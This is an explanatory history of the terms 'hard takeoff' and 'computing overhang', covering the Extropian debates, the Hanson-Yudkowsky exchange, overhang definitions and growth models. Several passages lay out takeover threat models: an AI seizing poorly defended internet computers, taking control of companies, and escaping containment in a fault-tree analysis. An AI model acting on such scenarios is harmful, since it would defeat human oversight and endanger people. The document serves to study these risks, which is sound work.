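# "Hard takeoff" and "computing overhang": where the terms came from and how they are used to argue about sudden AI progress

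## What "hard takeoff" means and where the phrase came from

"Hard takeoff" and "computing overhang" are terms from the debate about whether artificial intelligence (AI) would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it suddenly, or gradually through stages that everyone could see. A hard takeoff is an advance so fast, and with so little warning, that people have no time to respond. A computing overhang exists when there is more computer hardware than current AI software uses well, so that better software could bring a sudden gain. Some writers propose that an overhang could cause a hard takeoff.

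Forecasters still disagree about how fast AI capabilities will improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, treats this as one of three main disagreements. The other two are how far current methods can go and how fast AI would then spread through society.

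Hardware is the machinery that calculates, and software is the instructions it follows. AI developers use both in two phases. In training, they build a model from data by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. In inference, they or their customers run the finished model. Both phases require compute, which is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or operations per second (FLOP/s).

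Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, with each improvement helping to make the next. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in 1965, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later made the argument famous by quoting it at length in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

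Good's passage describes a mechanism but gives no timetable. His explosion could take an afternoon or forty years, depending on how long each machine takes to design its successor and how much better the successor is. An intelligence explosion is therefore different from a hard takeoff, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum defines the explosion as the loop of AI creating smarter AI, and a hard takeoff as a quick and sudden transition to superintelligence. "Singularity", the older word, is looser than either. Writers have used it for extremely fast technological change, for the self-improvement loop, and for the point beyond which humans can no longer predict anything.

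### The idea before the phrase

Vinge's 1993 essay, first presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, already described a fast and unexpected runaway. He expected it to happen "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and thought the event that set it off would probably surprise even the researchers. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been inert and that they were only adjusting some parameters. He asked what the world would look like a month or two later, "or a day or two".

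A more exact timetable came from Dan Clemmensen, a contributor to the Extropians mailing list for people who hoped to transform humanity through technology. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) imagined a partnership of software and one or more humans that becomes slightly more inventive than the cleverest person alive. The partnership rewrites its own software until it makes the best possible use of every computer it can reach, probably the whole internet, which Clemmensen thought would take a few hours at most. It then gains control of companies and orders new machine tools. He estimated that a human-level intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this step, but that the partnership might need only hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another regular on the list and later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought even this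 too cautious. In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Yudkowsky (1997) wrote that the transition might take "considerably less than two weeks" if the partnership found protein-synthesis machines online.

By May 1998 the two sides had names, though not the ones that lasted. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, called his own scenario the "spike" and that of fellow list member Anders Sandberg the "swell". One person or a handful would start the spike, which would take days or weeks and produce a single superintelligence. A large part of the research community, or society as a whole, would bring about the swell over perhaps a decade and produce many superintelligent minds. Clemmensen admitted that past advances supported Sandberg's view, since movable type and the computer had both amplified human intelligence without setting off a spike. But he argued that a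 spike can happen only once, so its absence from the record proves little.

His three lines are worth remembering, because the vocabulary that replaced "spike" and "swell" mostly lost them.

### The earliest uses found

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the introduction to the resulting collection.

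Vinge's answers to the thirteen contain the earliest uses of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" found so far. They have no exact date, but list members were quoting them by 7 September. In his answer to the philosopher Max More, he equated a soft takeoff with a slow transition, called it much safer, and said he hoped for one. Elsewhere he attributed a soft-takeoff scenario to the roboticist Hans Moravec. He also warned of a "hard take-off during an arms race", in which two states are each convinced that final victory goes to whoever builds a superintelligence first. They spy on each other with ever better technology until the race comes down to a few final hours, when both take enormous risks. He thought that might be a real extinction event.

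The better-known text came a little later. On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message to the list, Vinge (1998), *Singularity: Vinge responds*, in which Vinge sorted the future into three cases "for planning purposes": no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He added that many different mechanisms could lie behind either kind of takeoff. Then, while calling it foolish to bet, he ranked the possibilities:

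1. a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", meaning one that grows out of networks of many small processors;
2. no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of very large software systems;
3. tied for third, the gradual amplification of human intelligence by computers, and "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines merging into one superorganism, from which Vinge expected a very gentle takeoff.

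Vinge used "hard takeoff" without defining it and wrote both "takeoff" and "take-off", which doesn't read like someone introducing a new term. Yudkowsky (1998) used the same metaphor that month, writing on 12 September in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that the enhancement of human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time". Vinge may have made up the phrase or picked it up in conversation. An earlier use could easily turn up in another archive, so the evidence only supports calling his the earliest use found.

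### What Yudkowsky added

Many readers associate the phrase with Yudkowsky, and some credit him with inventing the vocabulary. In the Substack post *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, daveshap writes that Yudkowsky coined "fast takeoff" in the early 2000s and defines it as a rise from about human level to vast superiority in days or even hours, which is what "hard takeoff" already meant. Vinge was using "hard takeoff" by September 1998, and the earliest use by Yudkowsky found so far is from December 2001.

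Yudkowsky's own messages from 1998 also support this, since they describe how AI would progress without using the phrase "hard takeoff". Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, argued on 8 September that a "seed AI", his term for an AI built to improve itself, would develop through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He reasoned that either each gain in intelligence makes the program efficient enough to produce a further gain, and the process sustains itself, or it doesn't and the process stalls. He thought steady, moderate improvement would happen only if humans kept intervening or someone added more computing power.

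Yudkowsky noticed that the fork doesn't specify how quickly events would unfold. He allowed that a seed AI might run slowly enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion". In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), an essay from the same year, he also allowed that an AI with too little hardware might stay at the human level for two or three doublings of computing power, or ten years at most, before it broke through. His best guess was still that AI would hit a bottleneck below human level and then snap straight past it.

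On 17 September, the day after Hanson forwarded Vinge's three cases, Yudkowsky divided opinion into "Strong Singularity" and "Soft" in a message also headed *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He would be unlikely to choose those labels if he had just coined "hard takeoff".

On 24 December 2001, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS*, sent the list a set of glossary entries that defined a hard takeoff as a singularity that takes "hours or weeks rather than months or decades". He gave three reasons why most such scenarios involve AI. An AI could probably absorb enormous amounts of computing power quickly. It would run on components that switch about two billion times a second, against some two hundred for a neuron, a ratio of ten million to one. And it could rewrite its own source code. He thought brain-computer interfaces might conceivably produce a hard takeoff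 too. He added a name and a date to several entries, crediting himself for "Friendly AI", "seed AI" and "neurohack" and Eric Drexler for "grey goo", but he credited nobody for "hard takeoff". He said at the outset that he did not know where some of the terms came from, so the missing credit hardly settles who used the phrase first, but he plainly wasn't claiming it as his own.

He tied the term to self-improving AI, and the association lasted. In *Re: singularity logic loop*, Yudkowsky (2002) answers a list member who remembered people discussing soft and hard takeoffs at Extro5, a transhumanist conference. The "hardest takeoff" the list member knew of, and associated with Yudkowsky and his circle, was one in which an AI writes all the remaining software for itself in the last few minutes. Vinge's favourite scenario in 1998, the awakening of a great mass of small networked devices, was no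 longer part of the discussion.

### How the meaning spread

For some years, people continued to describe a hard takeoff on a time scale close to the one the Extropians had used. In a September 2004 comment on the blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Brian Atkins described a hard takeoff that people could later look back on as "75.8 hours in 2018".

A year later Vinge defined the terms in his notes for a talk at the Accelerating Change conference. A soft takeoff, Vinge (2005) wrote, takes years, and people might argue about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes "without obvious precursors". He gave Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" as a fictional example of a hard takeoff, and pointed to Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil for the soft kind. He compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and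 imagined it as the by-product of an innocent experiment, an accidental marketing triumph, or the climax of an arms race. He saw plenty of reasons for hope about a soft takeoff and very few about a hard one. When Marshall asked him in a later interview, *time will tell*, which was more likely, Vinge replied that superintelligence growing out of the internet looked like a plausible soft takeoff, while the other routes could go either way, perhaps depending on whether a military arms race was under way.

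The boundary between hard and soft takeoff later moved. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later debate took place, defines a hard takeoff as one that lasts "minutes, days, or months" and a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. An older version of the entry, LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, has the same figures. A six-month transition is therefore hard by the wiki's definition, but it was soft, or at least not hard, by Yudkowsky's in 2001, because his glossary used months as the contrast with a hard takeoff.

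Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen who had commented on Vinge in 1998, divided takeoffs into three classes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He connected these classes to how much time people would have to respond. A slow takeoff gives political institutions time to adapt, while a fast one would be over before anyone could deliberate. Bostrom's "fast" is close to Vinge's "hard", but his "slow" is much slower than Vinge's "soft", and much of what Vinge would have called soft is "moderate" in Bostrom's terms.

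"FOOM" imitates the sound of something going up all at once. It became the usual nickname for a hard takeoff after Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject on a blog in 2008, an exchange that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* briefly recounts. Sceptics used the word as freely as believers. Hanson, who argued for gradual change, wrote both "AI Go Foom" and "Emulations Go Foom", which appear in the collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues.

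"Fast" and "slow" later became the common terms. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky quotes this definition to dispute it. A takeoff that is slow in this sense could transform the world sooner than a fast one, because weaker AI systems would already be speeding everything up. The LessWrong essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the terms confuse how smooth the change is with how soon it comes, and warns that policymakers will misunderstand them. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and its second choice is "soft" and "hard", which have the longer history.

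### Four properties under one name

Part of the trouble is that people who say "hard takeoff" usually have several things in mind at once. Four are worth pulling apart.

*Short duration* means that little calendar time passes between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Every definition above includes this, and Yudkowsky's 2001 definition includes little else. The measured time depends on whether you start counting when AI can do the work of a competent researcher or when it matches people at everything.

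*Lack of warning* means that people do not see the change coming in time to act on it. Vinge's comparison to an earthquake fits this meaning, because the causes of earthquakes build up for years but are hard to read. Warning also depends on where people look. In the exchange over Christiano's definition, Yudkowsky says that in the future he considers most likely, the economy keeps growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. Anyone watching only the growth figures would get no warning, though engineers inside an AI company might get a good deal of it.

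A *discontinuity* is a jump in a measured trend that equals many years of earlier progress. If the best score on a test has risen by two points a year for a long time and then rises by thirty at once, the jump equals fifteen years of progress. Whether an advance is a discontinuity depends on the measurement, so the same new system can be a leap on one test and an ordinary advance on another. Yudkowsky's "snap" is a discontinuity.

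*Concentration* means that one project, or one machine, becomes far more capable than all the others. The LessWrong wiki includes it in the definition by calling a hard takeoff a "local" increase in capability, and Clemmensen's spike was also concentrated. Vinge's favourite scenario of 1998 seems not to be, since a very hard takeoff spread over countless small processors need not centre on a single project.

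A takeoff can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose that a dozen companies publish their results and stay roughly level with one another, and that some agreed measure of AI capability doubles over twelve months. AI does more of the research each time, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first three doublings take 21 months, and the next seven, which multiply capability by 128, take just under three months in total. If AI reaches about human level at month 21, the takeoff is short. Yet there is no discontinuity, because anyone could have drawn the curve after the third doubling. There is also no concentration, because the companies stay roughly level, and anyone tracking the measure has had plenty of warning.

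Suppose instead that one laboratory finds a new design, and its first test shows a jump equal to fifteen years of earlier progress. But the system has only just reached human level, and it learns from physical experiments that greater intelligence can't speed up. The LessWrong wiki lists this dependence on real-time feedback as a reason to expect a soft takeoff. The laboratory has a large lead, but the system takes eight years to go from human level to far beyond it, and it does so in full public view.

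The two cases call for different evidence. A record of past technological jumps is relevant to the second but hardly to the first, which involves no jump. A model of how quickly AI research could speed itself up is relevant mainly to the first. It is also unclear whether the dozen companies' three-month takeoff counts as "hard". It is fast enough for the LessWrong wiki's definition, but it is not the "local" increase that the definition also requires. It is too slow for Yudkowsky's 2001 definition. It is also too slow for Vinge's 2005 definition, and it comes with far too much warning.

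## What "computing overhang" means and where the phrase came from

"Computing overhang" is the younger of the two terms, and people agree even less about what it means. It began as "hardware overhang", which many writers still use, and "compute overhang" is now common too. The earliest known use of any of the three phrases is from December 2008, ten years after Vinge wrote about hard and soft takeoffs.

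### The idea and its first name

Clemmensen's 1996 scenario already relied on spare hardware, because his partnership of software and humans grew by making better use of computers that other people had bought. Carl Shulman, who by 2010 worked at the Singularity Institute, stated the idea more exactly in the blog post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* on 22 November 2008. A brain emulation is a program that reproduces the workings of a person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. Shulman imagined a project whose emulated engineers had come to cost less to run than human engineers cost to hire. The project could then expand its staff simply by adding computers.

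His model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing equipment the project has. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on how much the project knows. Knowledge then grows at the rate

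$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

which is just the number of emulated researchers at work. Suppose that efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge. Knowledge then doubles at regular intervals, and a project with ten times the hardware doubles it ten times as often. On a small hardware base, Shulman argued, the benefit of each software improvement may vanish as the next one gets harder to find. On a large base the improvements feed one another and cause an intelligence explosion. He thought a national government could provide the large base immediately by handing over much of the country's server capacity, enough for many millions of copies.

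Shulman didn't use the word "overhang", but Yudkowsky did the following month in his blog debate with Hanson. He described "a subtler sort of hardware overhang" in the speed of ordinary processors, which took about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Nobody knew how to turn that speed into thinking, and he expected "a huge, discontinuous jolt" if somebody found out. The word "subtler" suggests that he had a plainer sort in mind and expected his readers to know it. He had just described an AI taking over poorly defended computers across the internet, so the plainer sort was probably a large stock of machines. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to be introducing the phrase, just as Vinge doesn't seem to be introducing "hard takeoff", so an earlier use may well turn up.

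### From "hardware overhang" to "computing overhang"

The argument reached an academic audience in October 2010, when Shulman and Sandberg (2010) presented *Implications of a software-limited singularity* at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. The paper examined the claim that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Anders Sandberg, whose gradual "swell" Clemmensen had argued against twelve years earlier, summarized the talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010). He used "hardware overhang" for what happens when the software arrives long after computers have become powerful enough to run it. The developers can then run many copies at once, or faster or bigger versions, so he and Shulman expected a late breakthrough to be more abrupt than an early one.

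Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was using the phrase by May 2011. The blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) reproduces a passage in which he warns that hardware keeps improving every year that the AI algorithm remains unsolved. He says the first AI would probably run on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed" for human-level intelligence, and would find an internet full of other computers to take over. Within three years, people had used the phrase to mean unused speed, room to run copies, and a single machine much more powerful than its task required.

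The exact phrase "computing overhang" appears in 2012 in an entry on LessWrong's wiki. A contributor called pedrochaves revised the entry between 9 and 13 October, according to LessWrong's edit history. Version 1.22 dates from 9 October, so someone had started the entry earlier. The Alignment Forum, a sister site, lists Alex_Altair as the entry's creator.

The entry cites "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. A preprint was available before the October edits, as Muehlhauser had linked to it by 31 March 2012 in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. The contributors may have taken the phrase from the chapter, but the citation is weak evidence of this, particularly because an editor copied it into the current version only in 2020. Who first wrote "computing overhang" remains unclear.

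Some writers kept using "hardware overhang" after the new wording appeared. A LessWrong commenter recalls that Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014), in his discussion of hard and soft takeoffs. The research group AI Impacts also used "hardware overhang" for the definition it published on 16 July 2018.

### Five meanings

By the early 2020s the phrase had so many meanings that one LessWrong author proposed giving it up in *Taboo "compute overhang"*. Other posts were citing it by April 2023. The title refers to the LessWrong custom of "tabooing" a word, which means spelling out what you mean instead of using the word. The author had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods,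 so the statement is uninformative unless you know which methods the speaker has in mind.

An invented example shows how much the meanings differ. A company owns 100,000 AI chips and uses all of them for 100 days to train the first AI that can do a human researcher's job. Running one copy of the finished model takes 20 chips. The world has 10 million such chips. Is there a computing overhang?

The overhang is very large if the term means *room for copies*. The company can run 5,000 copies on its own chips the day training ends, and the world's chips could run 500,000. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term this way, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. It contrasts this with a future in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays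 rare for a while.

In April 2024, devrandom adopted the AI Impacts definition in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, believing that it matched the original use. It matches Sandberg's use in 2010 quite well, but Yudkowsky's in 2008 was about speed. The post's more important point is that training a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, takes far more hardware than running one. If this approach led to human-level AI, the machines used for training could then run millions of copies. Room for copies can therefore exist even when hardware has not sat unused for years before the software arrives, as with the invented company, which used every chip it had and still gets 5,000 artificial researchers.

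The answer changes if overhang means *a leap in algorithms*. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* first defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Suppose the company's training method needs 20 per cent less compute than last year's to get the same result, and the rest of its advance came from buying chips. A 20 per cent saving is hardly "far more efficiently", so by this definition there is no overhang. But the entry then applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, and describes AGIs that need only a small fraction of the easily available hardware. Twenty chips out of ten million is a tiny fraction, so by that description the company has a very large overhang.

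LessWrong's example of an overhang comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark production-planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is good evidence that algorithms can matter more than hardware, at least for one kind of problem. But the gains need not have been sudden, because an algorithm that doubles in speed about once a year also becomes 43,000 times faster in fifteen years.

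The entry also gives a reason to expect better algorithms for AI. The human brain evolved without regard to how a computer might imitate it, so its methods are unlikely to be the most efficient ones for a computer to run. One commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* thought that asking how easily researchers might find such methods could answer the author's objection. On this view, the important possibility is that researchers need only one or a few easy insights to build AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs so far.

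The post's preferred meaning is a third one, *room for larger training runs*: there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest runs. Andy Jones had something like this in mind in 2020, when he asked whether AI was already in an overhang. The invented company has almost no overhang in this sense, because it trained on all the chips it owned. If it can rent another 50,000 at short notice, its next run can be only one and a half times as large. If it had trained on 1,000 of its chips, it could have started a run a hundred times larger right away.

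A fourth meaning is *hardware that builds up during a pause*. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog expected many technologies to avoid this because they are limited by research on the technology itself. For AI the limit might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause their most advanced work. Suppose governments forbid new training runs for two years, while the number of chips a company can afford doubles each year. The company's first run after the ban can be four times as large as its last run before it.

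The last meaning is *room for a better design*. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* proposed calling this a "post-AGI" overhang, since it concerns how much the first human-level AI could still improve. The gap is between the intelligence of the first AGI and that of a more efficient design trained with the same compute. The commenter first described it as a gap in compute, but corrected this after another reader asked what the gap was between. Suppose a better design, trained on the same 100,000 chips for the same 100 days, would produce an AI that does a month's research in a day. The company has a thirtyfold overhang, but it cannot know this when it finishes its first model, because nobody has found the better design yet.

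So the same company has room for 5,000 copies, a small gain in algorithms, room for a slightly larger run, no overhang from a pause unless one happens, and a large but invisible gap in design. These quantities have different units, so comparing their sizes makes little sense. Two of them even move in opposite directions, because training on every chip it can get leaves a developer with no room for a larger run but with the most hardware for running copies afterwards.

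### Other overhangs

Several commenters on the "Taboo" post agreed that writers should avoid the phrase or define it each time. One said they had used it to discuss topics well beyond the five meanings above, including the chance that "a couple hackers in a garage" make a breakthrough that the leading laboratories have missed, how visible AI progress is to outsiders, and how well limits on compute could control AI. All of these depend on how much an AI developer can do with little hardware, but each calls for its own evidence. The author added that forecasts should consider how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could use if it wanted, since the global supply matters less.

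The first word of the phrase can mislead. *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* uses "algorithmic overhang" for hardware that has run ahead of algorithms, while an essay by Steven Byrnes that it links to uses "hardware overhang" for the same thing. Both names are defensible, since "hardware" refers to what is in surplus and "algorithmic" to what is missing. A commenter on the post noticed the inconsistency and suggested the clumsy but clear "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang".

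"Capability overhang" is a more recent phrase for abilities that finished models already have but users do not yet exploit. If the invented company's customers used its artificial researcher only to correct their spelling, the capability overhang would be large. Customers could close it by learning what the model can do, or someone could build a product that makes this easy, without any new algorithms or chips. That could happen quickly and surprise people who had judged the model by how its customers used it. But the gain is limited to what the model can already do, whereas a computing overhang lets developers build or run something new.

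### How an overhang relates to a hard takeoff

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use a fault tree to relate the two phrases. Engineers use fault trees to study nuclear power plants and other dangerous systems. They put the disaster at the top and work downwards through the events that could cause it, marking whether all the events must occur or any one is enough. In Barrett and Baum's tree, the disaster is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people.

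One branch of the tree concerns failures to contain the AI. It divides takeoffs into hard and soft ones, and any one of three routes is enough for a hard takeoff:

- an abundance of available hardware lets the AI take off rapidly, which Barrett and Baum equate with a hardware overhang;
- the AI rapidly develops faster hardware;
- the AI rapidly develops smarter software.

Slower versions of the same three routes lead to a soft takeoff. In the slow version of the first, the AI acquires more hardware gradually. Barrett and Baum mention the objection that an AI that can get more hardware than its designers intended could probably get much of the world's hardware all at once. They leave the question open and give no probabilities for any of the routes, so their tree shows ways a hard takeoff might happen but gives no evidence about which is likely.

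A hard takeoff can happen without an overhang. An AI might use every existing chip as well as any program could, then design much faster chips and find a way to make them within days. Whether a hard takeoff through software involves an overhang depends on the definition. If an AI becomes far more capable by rewriting its own code on the same machines, a better design was possible all along, which is an overhang in the fifth sense above. By the AI Impacts definition, there may have been no overhang, because the first version might have needed all the available machines to run a single copy.

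An overhang also does not have to lead to a hard takeoff. In the hypothetical example, other owners hold 99 per cent of the world's chips and are already using them. If the company needs five years to buy or rent enough of them, the 500,000 artificial researchers will arrive over five years, where people can see it happening. The 5,000 it can run on the first day are a greater concern, but they may spend much of their time waiting for experiments that more hardware can't speed up.

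## The argument that self-improving AI would advance suddenly, and the replies

The longest argument about hard takeoff concerns the third route in Barrett and Baum's tree, in which an AI rapidly writes smarter software. Yudkowsky made the case for it in a December 2008 blog post, "Hard Takeoff", part of an exchange with Hanson that was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

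### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to reinvesting the returns on a bond. Suppose that a $1,000 bond pays 5 per cent a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $1,000 after twenty years. An owner who buys more bonds with it has gained about $1,650, and the gap keeps widening. The first owner's gain follows a straight line, while the second owner's holdings follow an exponential curve:

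$$y = m\,t \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y, \quad \text{so} \quad y = e^{mt}$$

Here *t* is time, *m* is the rate of return and *y* is the quantity that grows. If *y* is an AI's ability, the first equation describes researchers of fixed ability who improve the AI at a steady pace. In the second, the AI does the research, so the pace depends on its current ability.

Yudkowsky thought that no earlier kind of progress had a complete feedback loop. Natural selection produced better brains, but those brains did not make the selection process any better. Human brains then accumulated knowledge at a roughly exponential rate or faster, but people could not use it to redesign their brains. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would complete the loop, because it would use its improved intelligence to make further improvements.

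As in 1998, he expected a closed loop either to stall or to accelerate rapidly. For AI to keep improving at a pace people could follow, the research would have to get harder at just the right rate as the AI got better, through every change of hardware and method. He called this the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought AI was unlikely to pass through it. He illustrated the point with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers whose brains were not improving had produced this exponential growth, and he thought it would be "really odd" if the curve stayed the same once the improving computers did the engineering.

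Yudkowsky had two further reasons to expect a jump. The first was that humans and chimpanzees have very different abilities, even though they share about 95 per cent of their DNA and their brains have much the same gross anatomy. There may therefore be a threshold at which a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for many adaptations to accumulate, and because programmers don't work the way evolution does.

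His other reason was that an AI would at some point become able to do AI theory. Editing its own code would not be enough. It would have to be capable of rewriting the field's standard textbook, and he expected the real runaway to start at about that point. (The post also discusses sudden gains in hardware, which are a separate reason to expect acceleration.)

### What the equation leaves open

A later commenter objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow growth. This is correct. Under the second equation, ability doubles every 0.69/*m* years, which is about twenty years if *m* is 0.035 per year, one year if *m* is 0.7, and one day if *m* is 250. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for a long time, and that growth is not called a hard takeoff.

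There is a keyhole in the mathematics, but it has nothing to do with *m*. To find it, allow the research to become easier or harder as the AI improves, by adding an exponent *a*:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y^{a}$$

When *a* is exactly 1, this is Yudkowsky's equation, and ability doubles at regular intervals. When *a* is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and *y* reaches infinity in a finite time, which in practice means growth continues until something outside the equation stops it. When *a* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Steady exponential growth therefore depends on an exact value, as Yudkowsky said.

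But missing that value doesn't mean that progress either stops or becomes too fast to follow. Suppose that *m* is 0.35 per year and that *y* starts at 1. After 5.7 years, *y* is 4 if *a* is 0.5, it is 7.4 if *a* is 1, and it has grown to infinity if *a* is 1.5. Even in the slowest case, *y* keeps growing and reaches 121 after 57 years. In the fastest case, *y* takes nearly three years to reach 4 and just over five to reach 100, then grows to infinity in the last seven months, so anyone measuring it would have years of warning.

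The argument therefore needs a further premise about speed, which doesn't follow from the equation. By the time the AI is improving itself, it must be turning each gain into the next much faster than human researchers do, and it must keep doing so until it is far beyond human level.

A reader called Phil raised much the same problem when the post appeared. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could calculate the course of a hard takeoff, so Phil asked how he could rule out one that lasted six months. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit Earth. He thought a takeoff on human timescales was a similarly small target.

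How small the chance is depends on the range of possible takeoff lengths. Suppose that a takeoff could last anything from one second to a million years, and that every tenfold step in that range is equally likely. The chance that it lasts between a month and thirty years is then about 19 per cent, which is low but far from negligible. Phil also argued that the chance should be higher because people will do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and the AI will depend on the human economy for parts even after that, so its development starts out on a human timescale. He added that if the runaway cannot start until an AI can rewrite a textbook, people might get years or decades of warning.

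Another commenter, luzr, doubted that the AI would find much in its code to improve. The program might be short and already well optimised, with the "mind" stored in a vast number of learned values that even the AI couldn't interpret. That is a fair description of today's language models. A third reader replied that an AI able to build a better AI doesn't need to edit itself. Self-improvement can therefore continue despite luzr's objection, but each round may take longer because the successor has to learn its own values.

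### Hanson's case for many small insights

Hanson had opened the debate a few weeks earlier with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve other tools, keeps the best ones for itself, and uses them to make better ones. Eventually its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools sometimes improve one another rapidly, he wrote, but the process usually ends soon. By his count, no more than three such episodes in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

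Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson thought this was close to an ideal test of whether a small group with a head start could get ahead of everyone else. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have made much difference, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

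On this view, no single AI project should get far ahead of the rest of the world. According to Hanson, a winner's lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors share standards and can learn what the others are doing. Life as we know it seems to have eliminated all its rivals, while farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information having become easier to copy.

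Yudkowsky proposed adding a factor he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this partly explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better mouse may save a programmer time, but it doesn't improve the programmer's brain. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the new factor, and he didn't see why an AI should build on its past successes any better than a human team with good tools.

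Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about self-improving AI because people still did all the thinking in his self-improvement loop. Hanson's claim about small insights is more useful because it applies directly to AI research. If progress consists of many small insights that rivals soon copy, one laboratory will find it hard to build a large lead.

That is an argument against concentration in a single project, but Hanson still expected fast growth. In a June 2008 blog post, quoted at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), he counted four earlier shifts to a faster mode of growth, beginning with animal brains and ending with industry. He expected the next shift to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. People might have very little time to respond, even if no single project controlled the growth.

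### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the issue as a ratio, which Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, restates as follows:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the AI, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed for one more unit of intelligence. Yudkowsky's exponential equation applies when the AI supplies all the effort, the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's models, the first doubling takes seven and a half months. By month 17.9 the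 AI is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the curve heads to infinity at month 18.

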